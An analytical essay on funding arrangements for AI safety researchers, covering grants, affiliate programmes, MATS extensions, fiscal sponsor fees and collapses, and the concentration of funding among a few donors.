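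AI tools have made some parts of working alone easier. Around the time of Hobbhahn's argument, an independent researcher complained of having no one to share the routine coding for experiments and no reviewer to catch mistakes. Coding agents can now do much of that coding and catch some of the mistakes. Coordinal's founder found that features he had built soon appeared in Claude Code. Agents can also help a researcher pursue a bad idea faster, so an experienced colleague is now more useful for choosing questions than for carrying out experiments.

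The Long-Term Future Fund, which funded Wentworth and many others, has closed. Several organisations now offer something between a grant and an ordinary job.

### Affiliates, shared offices and extensions

Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and economics into AI safety. Its *Affiliate Program* offers $6,000 to $10,000 a month for full-time work over six to 12 months, with quarterly retreats and help with research, engineering and strategy. A year at the top rate comes to $120,000, which equals the researcher's budget and doesn't include the cost of the support. Affiliates can work from anywhere. In its original call, PIBBSS asked them to write quarterly reports, attend the retreats and commit to making progress. The programme isn't actively taking new people.

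The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing suffering on an enormous scale, started a similar scheme in June 2026 and had four affiliates by November. According to CLR's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026), affiliates choose their own questions and working hours. By default, they meet a research manager every week, and each quarter they submit a report and receive written feedback. CLR employs them on one-year contracts, so it handles their payroll and, in most cases, a UK visa. Renewal depends on the quality of their research.

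CLR wants people who can make substantial progress "without close supervision". That makes sense for a small team, but the weekly meetings then go to the people who need them least. The FAR.AI researcher's juniors would probably not get in. The deception researcher probably wouldn't either, unless the project aimed to reduce the kind of suffering CLR is concerned with.

A shared office gives independent researchers colleagues without giving them a manager. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023 and has housed Apollo Research, several training programmes and people on independent grants. In an early funding proposal, LISA put the cost of a basic office for 120 researchers at $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 each. That is about 8% of the researcher's budget, so the office is worth its cost if it helps the researcher do about 8% more work, or one extra month's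 work a year.

LISA also proposed fellowships of about $100,000 a year, in which fellows would meet its research director biweekly and submit a progress report every three months. Ten fellowships and subsidised desks for other researchers would have brought the annual cost to $3.74 million. The proposal listed papers by people who worked mainly from the office, including one on detecting when a language model lies by asking it unrelated questions. Many residents also belonged to universities or companies, so LISA deserves only some of the credit for these papers.

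Among MATS scholars who signed up for a London desk in 2024, 58% came regularly, 25% came less often and 17% spent little or no time there. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) announced a further $1.65 million for LISA, so its main funder was evidently satisfied. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Kidd and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, among the trustees. A newcomer at LISA can therefore meet useful people quickly, but they will largely be people whose references funders already rely on.

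In 2025, GovAI, which studies AI governance, tried offering co-working space in London. It also took its largest group of year-long visitors and hosted 74 people on three-month fellowships.

Extensions after training programmes have changed the most. In 2024 MATS let scholars continue for four months after its ten-week programme, and accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. Each needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. The extension was therefore a direct grant with supervision added. By summer 2026 MATS was paying for extensions itself, so outside grantmakers no longer shared the decision about who continued. MATS says about 75% of its fellows continue into an extension of six to 12 months.

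The programme also buys more computing than most individuals could. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort received $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026), or about $18,000 over ten weeks. The deception researcher had budgeted $15,000 for the whole year.

| Arrangement | Pay | Length | Regular supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | $120,000 in this example | One year | Only what the researcher arranges |
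| Principles of Intelligence affiliate | $6,000–10,000 a month | 6–12 months | Quarterly reports and retreats, with tailored support |
| CLR affiliate | Salary, adjusted for location | One year, renewable | Weekly meetings and quarterly reviews |
| Desk at LISA | None without a fellowship | Depends on the researcher's own funding | None without a fellowship |
| MATS extension | Fully funded | 6–12 months | Mentor and research manager |

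None of these arrangements guarantees money for longer than a year. Affiliates come up for renewal about as often as people on grants do, though their manager will know their work much better than a grantmaker would. A permanent job at an institute with funding for several years is more secure, and Hobbhahn's engineers with families would probably insist on one.

### What happened to the people who took part

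MATS has published the most about its alumni. After the 2024 extension, it reported that about 75% of scholars had published their work in some form, including blog posts and code. It described the share with a paper accepted at a conference both as 57% of those who published and as 57% of the whole cohort. If the first is correct, only about 43% of the cohort had a paper accepted.

Eighteen of the 36 scholars answered questions about their careers five months later. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, and three had no work. Six were doing independent research, more than had joined established organisations. Most had wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. A third of the respondents had therefore gone from supervision to working alone, and they needed the kind of direct grant that has since become harder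 to find.

Scholars valued the research managers, who met them weekly, helped them plan papers around conference deadlines and listened when things went badly. They found this support more helpful in the extension than in the main programme, partly because their mentors were less involved by then. Their accounts are the best testimony that accountability helps people who already know how to do research, but they received the support for free.

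Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship. He estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, but he judged this quickly and without a formal definition. He also counted only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field may well leave the fellowship off their profiles, so the estimate could be too high.

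Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much difference the fellowships made. Suppose a programme takes 100 people and 80 of them later work in AI safety. If 65 would have done so anyway, the programme changed 15 careers. If some of those 15 took jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled, the field gained fewer than 15 people. Counting people who would have entered the field anyway is a bigger problem for competitive programmes, because they pick the applicants most likely to succeed without them. In one MATS survey, 30% of the alumni who answered said they would have taken part without a stipend.

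Participants can only guess what would have happened without the programme. In a survey that 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines a weak claim with a stronger one. In a later survey, from 2025, alumni explained how the programme had helped them, and MATS (2026) counted 32 who named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a mentor's reference and only 13 one-to-one support from the MATS team. rmoehn would recognise the importance of connections and references. A funder should value these career benefits less than the researcher does, because a better CV can decide who gets a job without improving any research.

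One way to check a programme's effect is to compare the people it accepted with those it nearly accepted. In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field found that none of 17 AI safety training programmes had published such a comparison, though all of them reject most applicants. The specialist suggested following applicants just above and just below the cut-off and counting how many worked full time in AI safety 18 months later. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. He also objected to selecting fellows at random for a trial, because mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own. The specialist pointed out that following up past applicants wouldn't require changing any cohort.

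Applicants who were narrowly rejected should make a good comparison group, because selection is far from precise. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026. MATS (2026) found that information from applications in earlier cohorts explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who was admitted but not how well they did. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, so applications may predict more across the whole pool. Still, some of the roughly 2,080 people MATS rejected must have been as good as some of those it admitted.

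The 2025 survey allows a rough comparison between alumni who stopped after the main programme and those who received more support by continuing into the extension. In the fifth to eighth cohorts, 26 of the 42 who stopped had published something since MATS (62%), against 35 of the 54 who continued (65%). The figures for papers at leading conferences were 31% and 35%. Those who continued had impressed a mentor and should have done better even without extra help, so the extension seems to have added little by this measure. But some who stopped presumably went straight to jobs with colleagues of their own, the latest cohort had hardly had time to publish, and alumni chose whether to answer the survey.

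When a funder has more good candidates than managers, it could test supervision more directly by giving them all the same money and choosing at random which half also get a desk and a weekly meeting. MATS could do this at the extension stage, after mentors have picked their fellows, which would avoid part of Kidd's objection. If supervision raised the share who publish from 60% to 80%, a trial would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. MATS could supply 135 for each group in one year from three cohorts of 120, with three-quarters continuing. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 in each group, or two to three years of MATS fellows.

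## Fees, control and dependence on one organisation

A donor who pays for an institute's supervision also pays for its administration, and often for one or two other organisations that the money passes through. The fees leave less money for research, and managers at each organisation gain some control over the work. If one of the organisations closes, the researcher may lose their salary and any money it was holding.

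### How the fees add up

Suppose a donor gives $120,000 through a grant platform to a new research institute that needs a fiscal sponsor because it isn't yet a charity. The platform keeps 5%, the sponsor charges 8%, and the institute spends 15% of what it receives on overhead, meaning administration instead of research. The 8% is the rate that Open Collective Foundation, a large American sponsor, charged projects before it closed, according to *2023 Network Announcements and Reflections*, a post for volunteer groups linked to the nonprofit Code for America.

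| Stage | Rate | Amount taken | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's gift | | | $120,000 |
| Platform | 5% (assumed) | $6,000 | $114,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor | 8% | $9,120 | $104,880 |
| Institute's overhead | 15% (assumed) | $15,732 | $89,148 |

The three organisations take $30,852, about 26% of the gift. Their rates add up to 28%, but the total is slightly lower because each rate applies to what the previous organisation passed on. To get $120,000 to the research, the donor would have to give about $161,500.

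A direct grant has costs too. If the researcher paid an accountant $3,000 and spent 50 hours on paperwork, worth another $3,000 at $60 an hour, $114,000 would be left. The institute's project, with $89,148, would have to achieve 28% more per dollar to match it. That is a lot to expect from office space and colleagues alone. But supervision that keeps a junior researcher from wasting three months of the year raises their productive time from nine months to 12, a gain of a third.

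Donors can avoid some of these costs. An institute with its own charitable status needs no sponsor, which would leave $96,900 in this example. An institute with a sponsor should have lower overhead, because the sponsor already runs its payroll and files its returns. A donor can ask each organisation which jobs its fee covers and question any that two of them list. Changing sponsors can also add a fee. Open Collective Foundation charged its 8% on money that a project brought from its previous sponsor, so a researcher who moved there with $60,000 unspent would have paid $4,800.

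### Growth, reputation and the main donor

Other objections to institutes would remain even if they charged no fees. An institute's managers must cover next year's salaries and rent whatever this year's research finds. This gives them reasons to seek growth, avoid embarrassment and keep their largest donor happy, none of which necessarily makes AI safer.

An essay on an online forum argued on similar grounds that more donors should fund talented people directly. A company that provides nothing useful loses its customers and closes, but a charity whose results are hard to measure can continue for years, and its waste tends to grow with its size. The essay used Emergent Ventures as its model. The economist Tyler Cowen makes grants to individuals through that programme, and says he trusts a capable person's sense of what matters more than his own. The essay also presented grants to individuals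 as a way to diversify, since people in one organisation tend to think alike. It made an exception for charities with measurable results, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, but suggested that its approach might suit work on existential risk particularly well.

One commenter couldn't tell what the essay was advising donors to fund, since an individual usually has projects and collaborators, and a lone researcher doesn't get better feedback than a team of three. The commenter suggested it might mean that individuals need the freedom to drop a bad project without losing their funding, that large collaborations slow people down, or that other funders neglect work until a formal team exists. For the researcher studying deception, the first reading would justify several years of pay with no fixed topic, while the last would justify a few months of seed money.

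The essay's author replied that funding an individual means letting them decide how to use the money, within limits, and judging the person more than the project. The person could still have a formal affiliation, like a professor who holds their own grant. This reply makes the proposal clearer but weakens the case against institutes, because an institute that lets its researchers choose their own questions would fit this description, while a direct grant tied to a detailed proposal would not.

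Another commenter, writing about AI specifically, said that several former alignment researchers had joined AI companies, and thought many of them now mostly helped make the models more capable. In this commenter's view, most of the best alignment work came from independent researchers and teams of three or four, although many independents got nowhere and organisations produced steadier output. Other alignment researchers would dispute that, and the commenter offered impressions instead of a count. The complaint also applies much more to a company with products to sell than to a nonprofit institute.

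The clearest example of managers putting donors first comes from outside AI. The San Francisco Parks Alliance held money for about 80 community groups as their fiscal sponsor. It spent at least $3.8 million that donors had given for particular purposes on its own running costs, according to KQED's *SF Parks Alliance to Shut Down Amid Misspending Scandal*. In its last months, its leaders told large donors about the trouble before they told the groups, which had the most urgent reason to know because their money was at risk. The former treasurer told city supervisors that the leaders had feared donations would "dry up" if donors understood how deep the problems were, according to Mission Local (2025).

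Nothing similar has come to light at an AI safety institute, but a milder version would be hard to detect. If Coefficient Giving provides most of an institute's budget, the institute's managers have a reason to propose work that Coefficient's staff like, and a researcher with a different idea may never get it in front of a funder. A direct grantee with a single funder is no freer and has less to bargain with. An institute with four funders can risk displeasing one of them.

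### What long-term funding does for scientists

The best-known evidence on scientific freedom comes from American biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity that supports its scientists for long periods, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, usually pay for a particular project over a shorter period and are harder to renew.

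The study followed 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and a comparison group of 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and held NIH grants. Because Hughes chooses exceptional people, the economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the investigators in publications, funding and other observable respects. They then compared how the two groups' work changed after the appointments.

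Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. We'd expect these extra failures if the investigators were taking more risks, but they are harder to explain if Hughes simply picked people who were about to succeed. The investigators also moved into new topics more often.

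The blog Nintil examined the study in detail and was less convinced by the 96%. Before their appointments, the investigators already had about 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. By the end of their careers they had about 2.65 times as many, an increase of only 16% in the raw ratio. Interviewers may also have noticed promise that publication counts don't show. The economists' model of who got appointed explained only 16% of the variation, and they acknowledged that they couldn't rule out skilful selection. A simpler estimate in the same study, which is less sensitive to trends that began before the appointments, is a 43% increase in top papers. That is still large, but some of it could reflect good choices by Hughes.

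Nintil also reviewed an evaluation of a similar federal programme, the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which between 2004 and 2006 awarded 35 scientists five years of flexible funding each. Experts rated their papers as more important than those of comparable scientists on ordinary grants. But each award cost about twice as much, and the same money spread over ordinary grants would have produced roughly twice as many papers. About 80% of unsuccessful applicants did at least part of the research anyway. Long, flexible grants seem most worthwhile for a funder who cares more about a few outstanding results than about total output.

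These studies provide little evidence on whether to use an intermediary. According to HHMI, the charity that funds them, Hughes investigators stay at their universities but become its employees. The scientists in the comparison group also worked at universities or similar institutions, which received and administered their federal grants. Both groups therefore had an organisation handling their money but were funded on different terms, so any benefit came from the Hughes programme's longer support and tolerance of failure.

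HHMI now appoints investigators for seven years, renewable after a review. Those who leave under its standard phase-out keep their full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two more years, according to HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*. A funder could offer AI safety researchers similar terms either directly or through an institute. In the same proportion, a funder making a one-year grant of $120,000 would set aside about $34,000 for the months after a refused renewal. Researchers who know they will have that money can more easily risk an experiment that might fail.

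Funding an institute doesn't automatically give its researchers this security. An institute with a three-year grant could still hire people on one-year contracts and keep the flexibility for its managers. A funder who cares about freedom should ask to see the researchers' contracts and find out who can make them change topic. Hughes also chooses people with proven records, so the economists' results are much less informative about someone in their first year of AI safety research, who may need correction more than freedom.

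### When the host closes

When an intermediary holds money for many people, its problems can affect all of them at once. Effective Ventures was a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that by November 2022 hosted 11 projects and three independent researchers. The projects included GovAI, 80,000 Hours and EA Funds. That month the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures had received millions of dollars from FTX and its foundation, and had expected more.

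Effective Ventures wasn't ready for a crisis. In mid-2022 its only in-house lawyer had just started and worked mainly on the British side, according to *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024). Robinson became head of the American charity in January 2023. Some projects had already spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but never paid, so they were in effect spending general funds that nobody had assigned to them. The charities had no procedure for a project that ran out of money.

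Hosted staff also lost some freedom to speak. For the first months, any public statement about FTX needed central approval, even from people whose projects had nothing to do with it, because one careless remark could have exposed every project to a lawsuit. The charities later loosened the rule, and Robinson remains unsure whether it was a mistake. An independent researcher would have decided alone whether to speak, though perhaps with the same legal advice.

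The projects kept their money. Robinson (2023) explained in *EV updates* that Effective Ventures paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. It used money that had come from FTX or that a donor had agreed to put towards the settlement, so other donations were safe. But the Effective Ventures charities also announced that every project would have to leave over the next year or two. 80,000 Hours completed its exit about 17 months later, after setting up two new British organisations, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025). EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism planned to leave as one organisation, aiming for July 2025, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

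Most of the projects had wanted to leave. Robinson thought that separating them would get each one more attention from its board and stop one project's legal trouble from reaching the others. He also noted that a charity holding more money is a more attractive target for lawsuits. People with direct grants from FTX could have faced claims as well, but one commenter on the settlement doubted that the estate would try hard to recover small sums when its lawyers charged up to $2,000 an hour. At that rate, 60 hours of work would cost as much as the researcher's entire grant. Robinson still sees a role for fiscal sponsors if somebody builds one properly from the start.

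Open Collective Foundation gave its projects much less time. On February 28, 2024, it told more than 600 hosted groups that it would dissolve at the end of the year. Strode (2024), in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024*, explained that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to cope, and that fixing this would cost more than it could afford. According to Open Collective, the separate company whose software the foundation used, groups could accept donations until March 15, employ people until June 30, and spend or transfer their money until September 30.

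A researcher hosted by Open Collective Foundation when it announced its closure would have had 16 days' notice before it stopped accepting money. If their funder paid quarterly, the foundation could not have accepted the April instalment. They would also have lost their employer within about four months, and possibly a visa that depended on the job. In October, *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported that some groups found new sponsors or set up their own charities, but many had to stop work. The foundation charged 8%, and one user wrote under the closure notice that they would gladly have paid 20%. A low fee does little for researchers if it doesn't cover the sponsor's costs.

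The harm is greater when the sponsor has already spent the groups' money. The Parks Alliance closed in June 2025. Eight years earlier, according to KQED's *How a Trusted SF Nonprofit Unraveled and Took Millions With It* (2025), a new programme director found within a month of starting that the Alliance was making badly recorded loans to the groups it hosted. In Philadelphia, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers lost more than $400,000 belonging to the groups it sponsored. In WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*, a founder of one group said people had laid off staff and had their cars towed. The sponsor's chief executive couldn't say when relief money would arrive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a proposal to copy San Francisco, where local philanthropists raised millions to compensate the affected groups there.

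### What to put in the contract

Researchers can reduce these risks before they sign. After an earlier collapse in California, the director of a Los Angeles sponsor told LAist that a project's money should sit in a separate account that the sponsor can use only for that project's expenses. American law requires a sponsor to respect such restrictions, and its directors can be personally liable if it doesn't. LexBlog describes one case in which more than $300,000 was to go to a programme's new sponsor, with penalties for the old sponsor's directors.

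However, the Parks Alliance also held restricted money and spent it anyway. Labelling money as restricted in the sponsor's accounts protects a project only if somebody checks that the money is still in the bank. A researcher could ask for a separate bank account with read-only access, or at least for monthly statements from the bank itself. The sponsor could also promise to tell its projects about serious financial trouble as soon as it tells its donors.

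The contract should also let the researcher move the remaining money to another charity within a fixed period, say 30 days, without an exit fee. The funder's agreement should let it send later instalments to the new host. A right to transfer is little use if the money has gone, so the size of each payment matters. If a funder pays the whole $120,000 at the start and the sponsor fails after three months, about $90,000 is at risk. With quarterly payments, no more than $30,000 would be at risk.

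### Keeping a donor at a distance

These risks can still be worth accepting when the donor has a stake in the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that an AI company's newest model deceives its users, and the company offers to fund the study. With a direct grant, the company would choose the researcher and decide whether to pay for a second year. The researcher would have a reason to soften the findings, so readers would have reason to distrust them even if they hadn't been softened.

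OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, announced in February 2026, goes to researchers through the UK AI Security Institute and Renaissance Philanthropy. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money pays for more projects from a pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. That timing protects the selection better than the company's promise not to influence it, since a donor who arrives after the reviews has little chance to shape them.

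The arrangement also lets OpenAI fund ideas that its own staff might not pick. The company said it wanted to support work that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", including research that would still matter if today's main methods failed. Its employees would find it hard to choose such projects fairly, because many of them work on those methods.

Administration costs money here too, though OpenAI didn't state the amount in its announcement. A 5% fee would be $375,000, enough to pay for three researchers like the one in the example, out of about 62 that the full gift could support. This seems a reasonable price if it makes the findings more believable.

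The protection against donor influence will probably be weaker in any later round. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund, and organisers hoping for another gift would have a reason to avoid projects that might embarrass the company. The institute also tests models from OpenAI and its competitors, so accepting the money creates a conflict of interest. The assurance about selection comes from OpenAI itself. Publishing the rankings made before the money arrived, alongside the list of funded projects, would let outsiders check it.

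A host can also expose researchers to risk from donors they have never dealt with. The three independent researchers at Effective Ventures had the same legal host as projects that had taken FTX's money, whether or not they had taken any themselves. The charities now check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and keep a list of people whose money they won't accept. Robinson doubts that these checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX. He thinks that would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

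## Many small funders or a few large ones

A researcher who doesn't want to depend on one host or donor can look for several, but how well that works depends on how money reaches the field. Funding is fragmented when organizations that don't coordinate each hold part of the money, have part of the information about applicants and make their own decisions. It is concentrated when one or two donors supply most of the money. AI safety has both problems, in different parts of its funding.

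### More funders, more forms

Direct grants can leave a field poorly coordinated. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, or about $7,200 each. Grants that small let many people try the work, but nobody plans how their projects fit together. Suppose 50 people with small grants all study deception in language models, and each spends three weeks building a set of test questions. Together they would spend 150 weeks, or about three working years, on a job that one institute would do once.

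Each new intermediary adds another application form and another standard, and often has to raise money too. In the summer of 2026, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund both opened to applicants. In September, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund, GTR, which has its own application process. *Find funding fast* listed four new opportunities connected with Manifund alone, several with deadlines days away. The Transformative AI Fund is still looking for donors.

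Applicants also have to keep up with changes. Coefficient Giving handed its career grants to BlueDot in September, so anyone using an old list would apply to the wrong funder. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time safety work and takes 12 days on average to decide, while the Transformative AI Fund quotes six to eight weeks. The researcher with the $120,000 budget could get a decision about a month sooner by knowing to apply to BlueDot.

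If 200 researchers each apply to six funders, they write 1,200 applications with separate forms or 200 with a shared form. At six hours per application, the shared form saves 6,000 hours, which at $60 an hour is worth $360,000, or three grants of $120,000.

Applicants can spend more time in total applying for a grant than the grant funds. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a fellowship that covers one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they spend more working days on applications than the fellowship funds.

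A shared application form saves funders less time than it saves researchers, because six funders who each read the same 200 applications still do 1,200 readings. It may even add work. If each researcher previously applied to only the two most suitable funders, the six funders did 400 readings in total, and a form that goes to all of them triples that. To save reading time, funders have to share their assessments as well.

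Six is also a realistic number. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* marks six of the 13 funders in its main table as taking general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. It expects them to give about $142 million in 2026, out of roughly $1.85 billion for all 13. That total counts some money twice because funders also give to each other, but more than 90% of it comes from funders that mostly find their own grantees or invite proposals on set topics. If the researcher applied to all six, they would be considered for about 8% of the money.

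### Waiting for someone else to pay

Investors want to back a good company early, because early money buys a larger share of it. The website of *Lightcone Commons* points out that donors instead have an incentive to wait. If someone else funds a project a donor likes, the donor can spend their own money on projects that only they care about.

Suppose two funders each think the researcher's $120,000 project would do as much good as $200,000 spent elsewhere. They can't talk to each other before deciding whether to pay. If both pay, they split the cost.

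| | Funder B pays | Funder B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Funder A pays** | A gains $140,000, B gains $140,000 | A gains $80,000, B gains $200,000 |
| **Funder A waits** | A gains $200,000, B gains $80,000 | Both gain nothing |

Each would rather pay alone than lose the project, but each does best when the other pays. Let p be the probability that B pays. On average, A gains $80,000 + $60,000p by paying and $200,000p by waiting. The two are equal when p is 4/7, or about 57%. If both funders pay with that probability, neither has a reason to change, and the chance that neither pays and the researcher loses the grant is 3/7 × 3/7, or about 18%, even though either funder would have been willing to cover the whole cost.

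Real funders can talk to each other, so the usual result is probably delay. Lightcone's earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, was partly a response to this. Its 2023 announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*, described "donor-chicken", in which donors hold back to see whether others will fund an organisation first. Each application could bring weeks or months of uncertainty, which makes small experiments burdensome for the people running them.

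In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered matching pledges, which pay out only as other donors give. With a $60,000 pledge at a one-to-one rate, a researcher would need to raise $60,000 elsewhere to receive all of it. This gives other donors more reason to contribute, since each of their dollars brings in another. The fund also hoped to make its grantees less dependent on it, and it gave applicants who accepted a pledge a boost in the evaluation. But the researcher has to find the other donors, some of whom would have given anyway. Lightcone Commons has dropped the special treatment of pledges. One commenter on its launch post pointed out that, under the old treatment, a grant from Coefficient Giving could have "matched" money that Dustin Moskovitz was giving through the platform.

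### Copying a rejection, or ignoring it

Funders who talk to each other can make a different mistake. If five funders reject a researcher because a first one did, the researcher has in effect applied only once. But when all six decide without consulting each other, a bad project can get funded if only one of them likes it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

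Suppose each funder, judging alone, approves a good project half the time and a bad one 10% of the time.

| How six funders decide | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| All copy the first funder | 50% | 10% |
| Any one can fund the project | 98% | 47% |
| Two must independently agree | 89% | 11% |

Requiring two independent approvals stops nearly as many bad projects as copying does, and funds far more of the good ones. These figures overstate how well any real group of funders would do, since their judgements are rarely independent. As their opinions converge, the results of every rule in the table move closer to those of the copying rule.

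How many funders should have to approve a project also depends on how much harm a bad one can do. One enthusiastic funder is enough for the deception research, but a second approval is worth the delay for work on dangerous pathogens.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses both approaches. About 40 people, whom it calls speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a fast grant alone. A grant from one of them guarantees that the fund's recommenders will consider the application in the next main round. One enthusiastic speculator can therefore get a project started, but other people decide whether it receives a larger sum. The weakness is that a researcher whom no speculator likes is unlikely to reach the recommenders, since over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculator's grant.

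Funders can also share what they know without asking others to copy their decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists projects that the fund's recommenders would have supported if there had been more money than Jaan Tallinn was giving. A donor reading the list learns that these projects missed out because the money ran out, not because they were rejected.

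### When one donor supplies most of the money

A large funder avoids many of these problems because it doesn't have to wait for other funders, can see when two applicants plan the same experiment, and can pay for something as big as Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient accounted for about 72% of the money that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* records for 2025, and about 54% of what it expects for 2026. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the funders' shares. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. By the Bulletin's figures, that number was 1.8 in 2025 and is expected to rise to 3.0 in 2026.

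Some of that improvement may not reach researchers. The 2026 total includes an estimated $250 million for an OpenAI Foundation programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November 1 the foundation had published no list of these grants and offered no way to apply for them. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

With so much money in one place, a single mistake can close off a line of research. If Coefficient's staff wrongly conclude that a method of detecting deception can't work, a researcher who disagrees has to find support in the other 46% of funding, much of which isn't open to applications. Funders may also refuse or withdraw support for reasons unrelated to the research. Lightcone Infrastructure has said that many of its earlier institutional funders cut or ended their support because of political or institutional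 constraints, even though they still thought its work was cost-effective. It wrote this while asking the public for donations, and the funders might give a different account. Lightcone could turn to individual donors only because it was already well known.

With Moskovitz joining Tallinn as a second funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round recommended $63.13 million in grants, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn's share was $34.10 million and Moskovitz's was $29.03 million. Freedom, one of the round's three tracks, received $31.22 million, although the organisers had expected $2 million to $4 million. An institute that planned its hiring around the estimates would have greatly underestimated the money available. If a donor left, it could overestimate by just as much.

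The two donors in that round were not always independent sources of money for grantees. On October 3 the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, citing public statements by him that it found objectionable. He had already received a speculator's grant, but neither funder would pay the rest of the grant. Some other projects that evaluators had recommended also received no money, because the company that runs the process did not arrange the grants. Its chief executive acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

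The fund has since asked nine outside organisations to comment on disputed grants, though they cannot approve or block the grants. It has named four of the nine, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, so some applicants may now be assessed by organisations that compete with them for staff and money.

### Several funders with the same fortune behind them

An applicant rejected by one funder can apply to another, but the same donor may be paying for both.

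| Funder | Where the money comes from | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Its own staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn and Moskovitz in the 2026 main round | 12 part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, two funds and smaller donors | Donors, advised by 15 evaluators |
| BlueDot Impact | Includes $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient | Its own staff |
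| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | Its own small team |

The first four still offer something a single office couldn't, because an evaluator at Lightcone Commons can back a project that Coefficient's staff think is hopeless, and Moskovitz will fund it if he has chosen to rely on that evaluator. This protects a researcher with an unusual idea against a grantmaker's mistake, but not against Moskovitz losing interest in AI safety or losing his money.

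Some funds even share judges. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund, runs the ARM Fund and is also a Lightcone evaluator. The deception researcher who applies to both the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone may get the same opinion twice. Before counting a new fund as a separate chance, an applicant should check whether anyone who hasn't already rejected them could approve the grant.

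By that test, Beckers's fund adds more diversity than its size suggests, since it brings a new donor and new judges. The Astralis Foundation adds more money and plans to give about $100 million in 2026. It has more than a dozen donors and takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. It makes the field less dependent on a few people, but this researcher can't apply to it because it doesn't accept unsolicited requests.

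### What happens if AI shares fall

Separate donors can also lose money together. Suppose the researcher's institute has four funders, and each has a 10% chance of stopping its grants within two years. If the four risks are unrelated, the chance of losing all of them is one in 10,000. If all four fortunes depend on AI shares and would fall together, the chance is one in ten. Real funders are somewhere in between, and if Chen's suspicion about Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes is right, both are near the second case. The newest sources of support are also tied to the AI industry. They include Anthropic's employees, the OpenAI Foundation and Nvidia, which sells AI chips and has committed computing worth $250 million to British safety and security research over five years.

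A crash wouldn't stop grants immediately. A donor with $10 billion in AI shares who gives away $1 billion a year would have $2 billion left after an 80% fall, enough for two years at the same rate. Moving $3 billion into cash beforehand would leave them with $4.4 billion, enough for more than four years. Similarly, a funder can protect its grantees by setting aside the full cost of a three-year grant when it promises the money.

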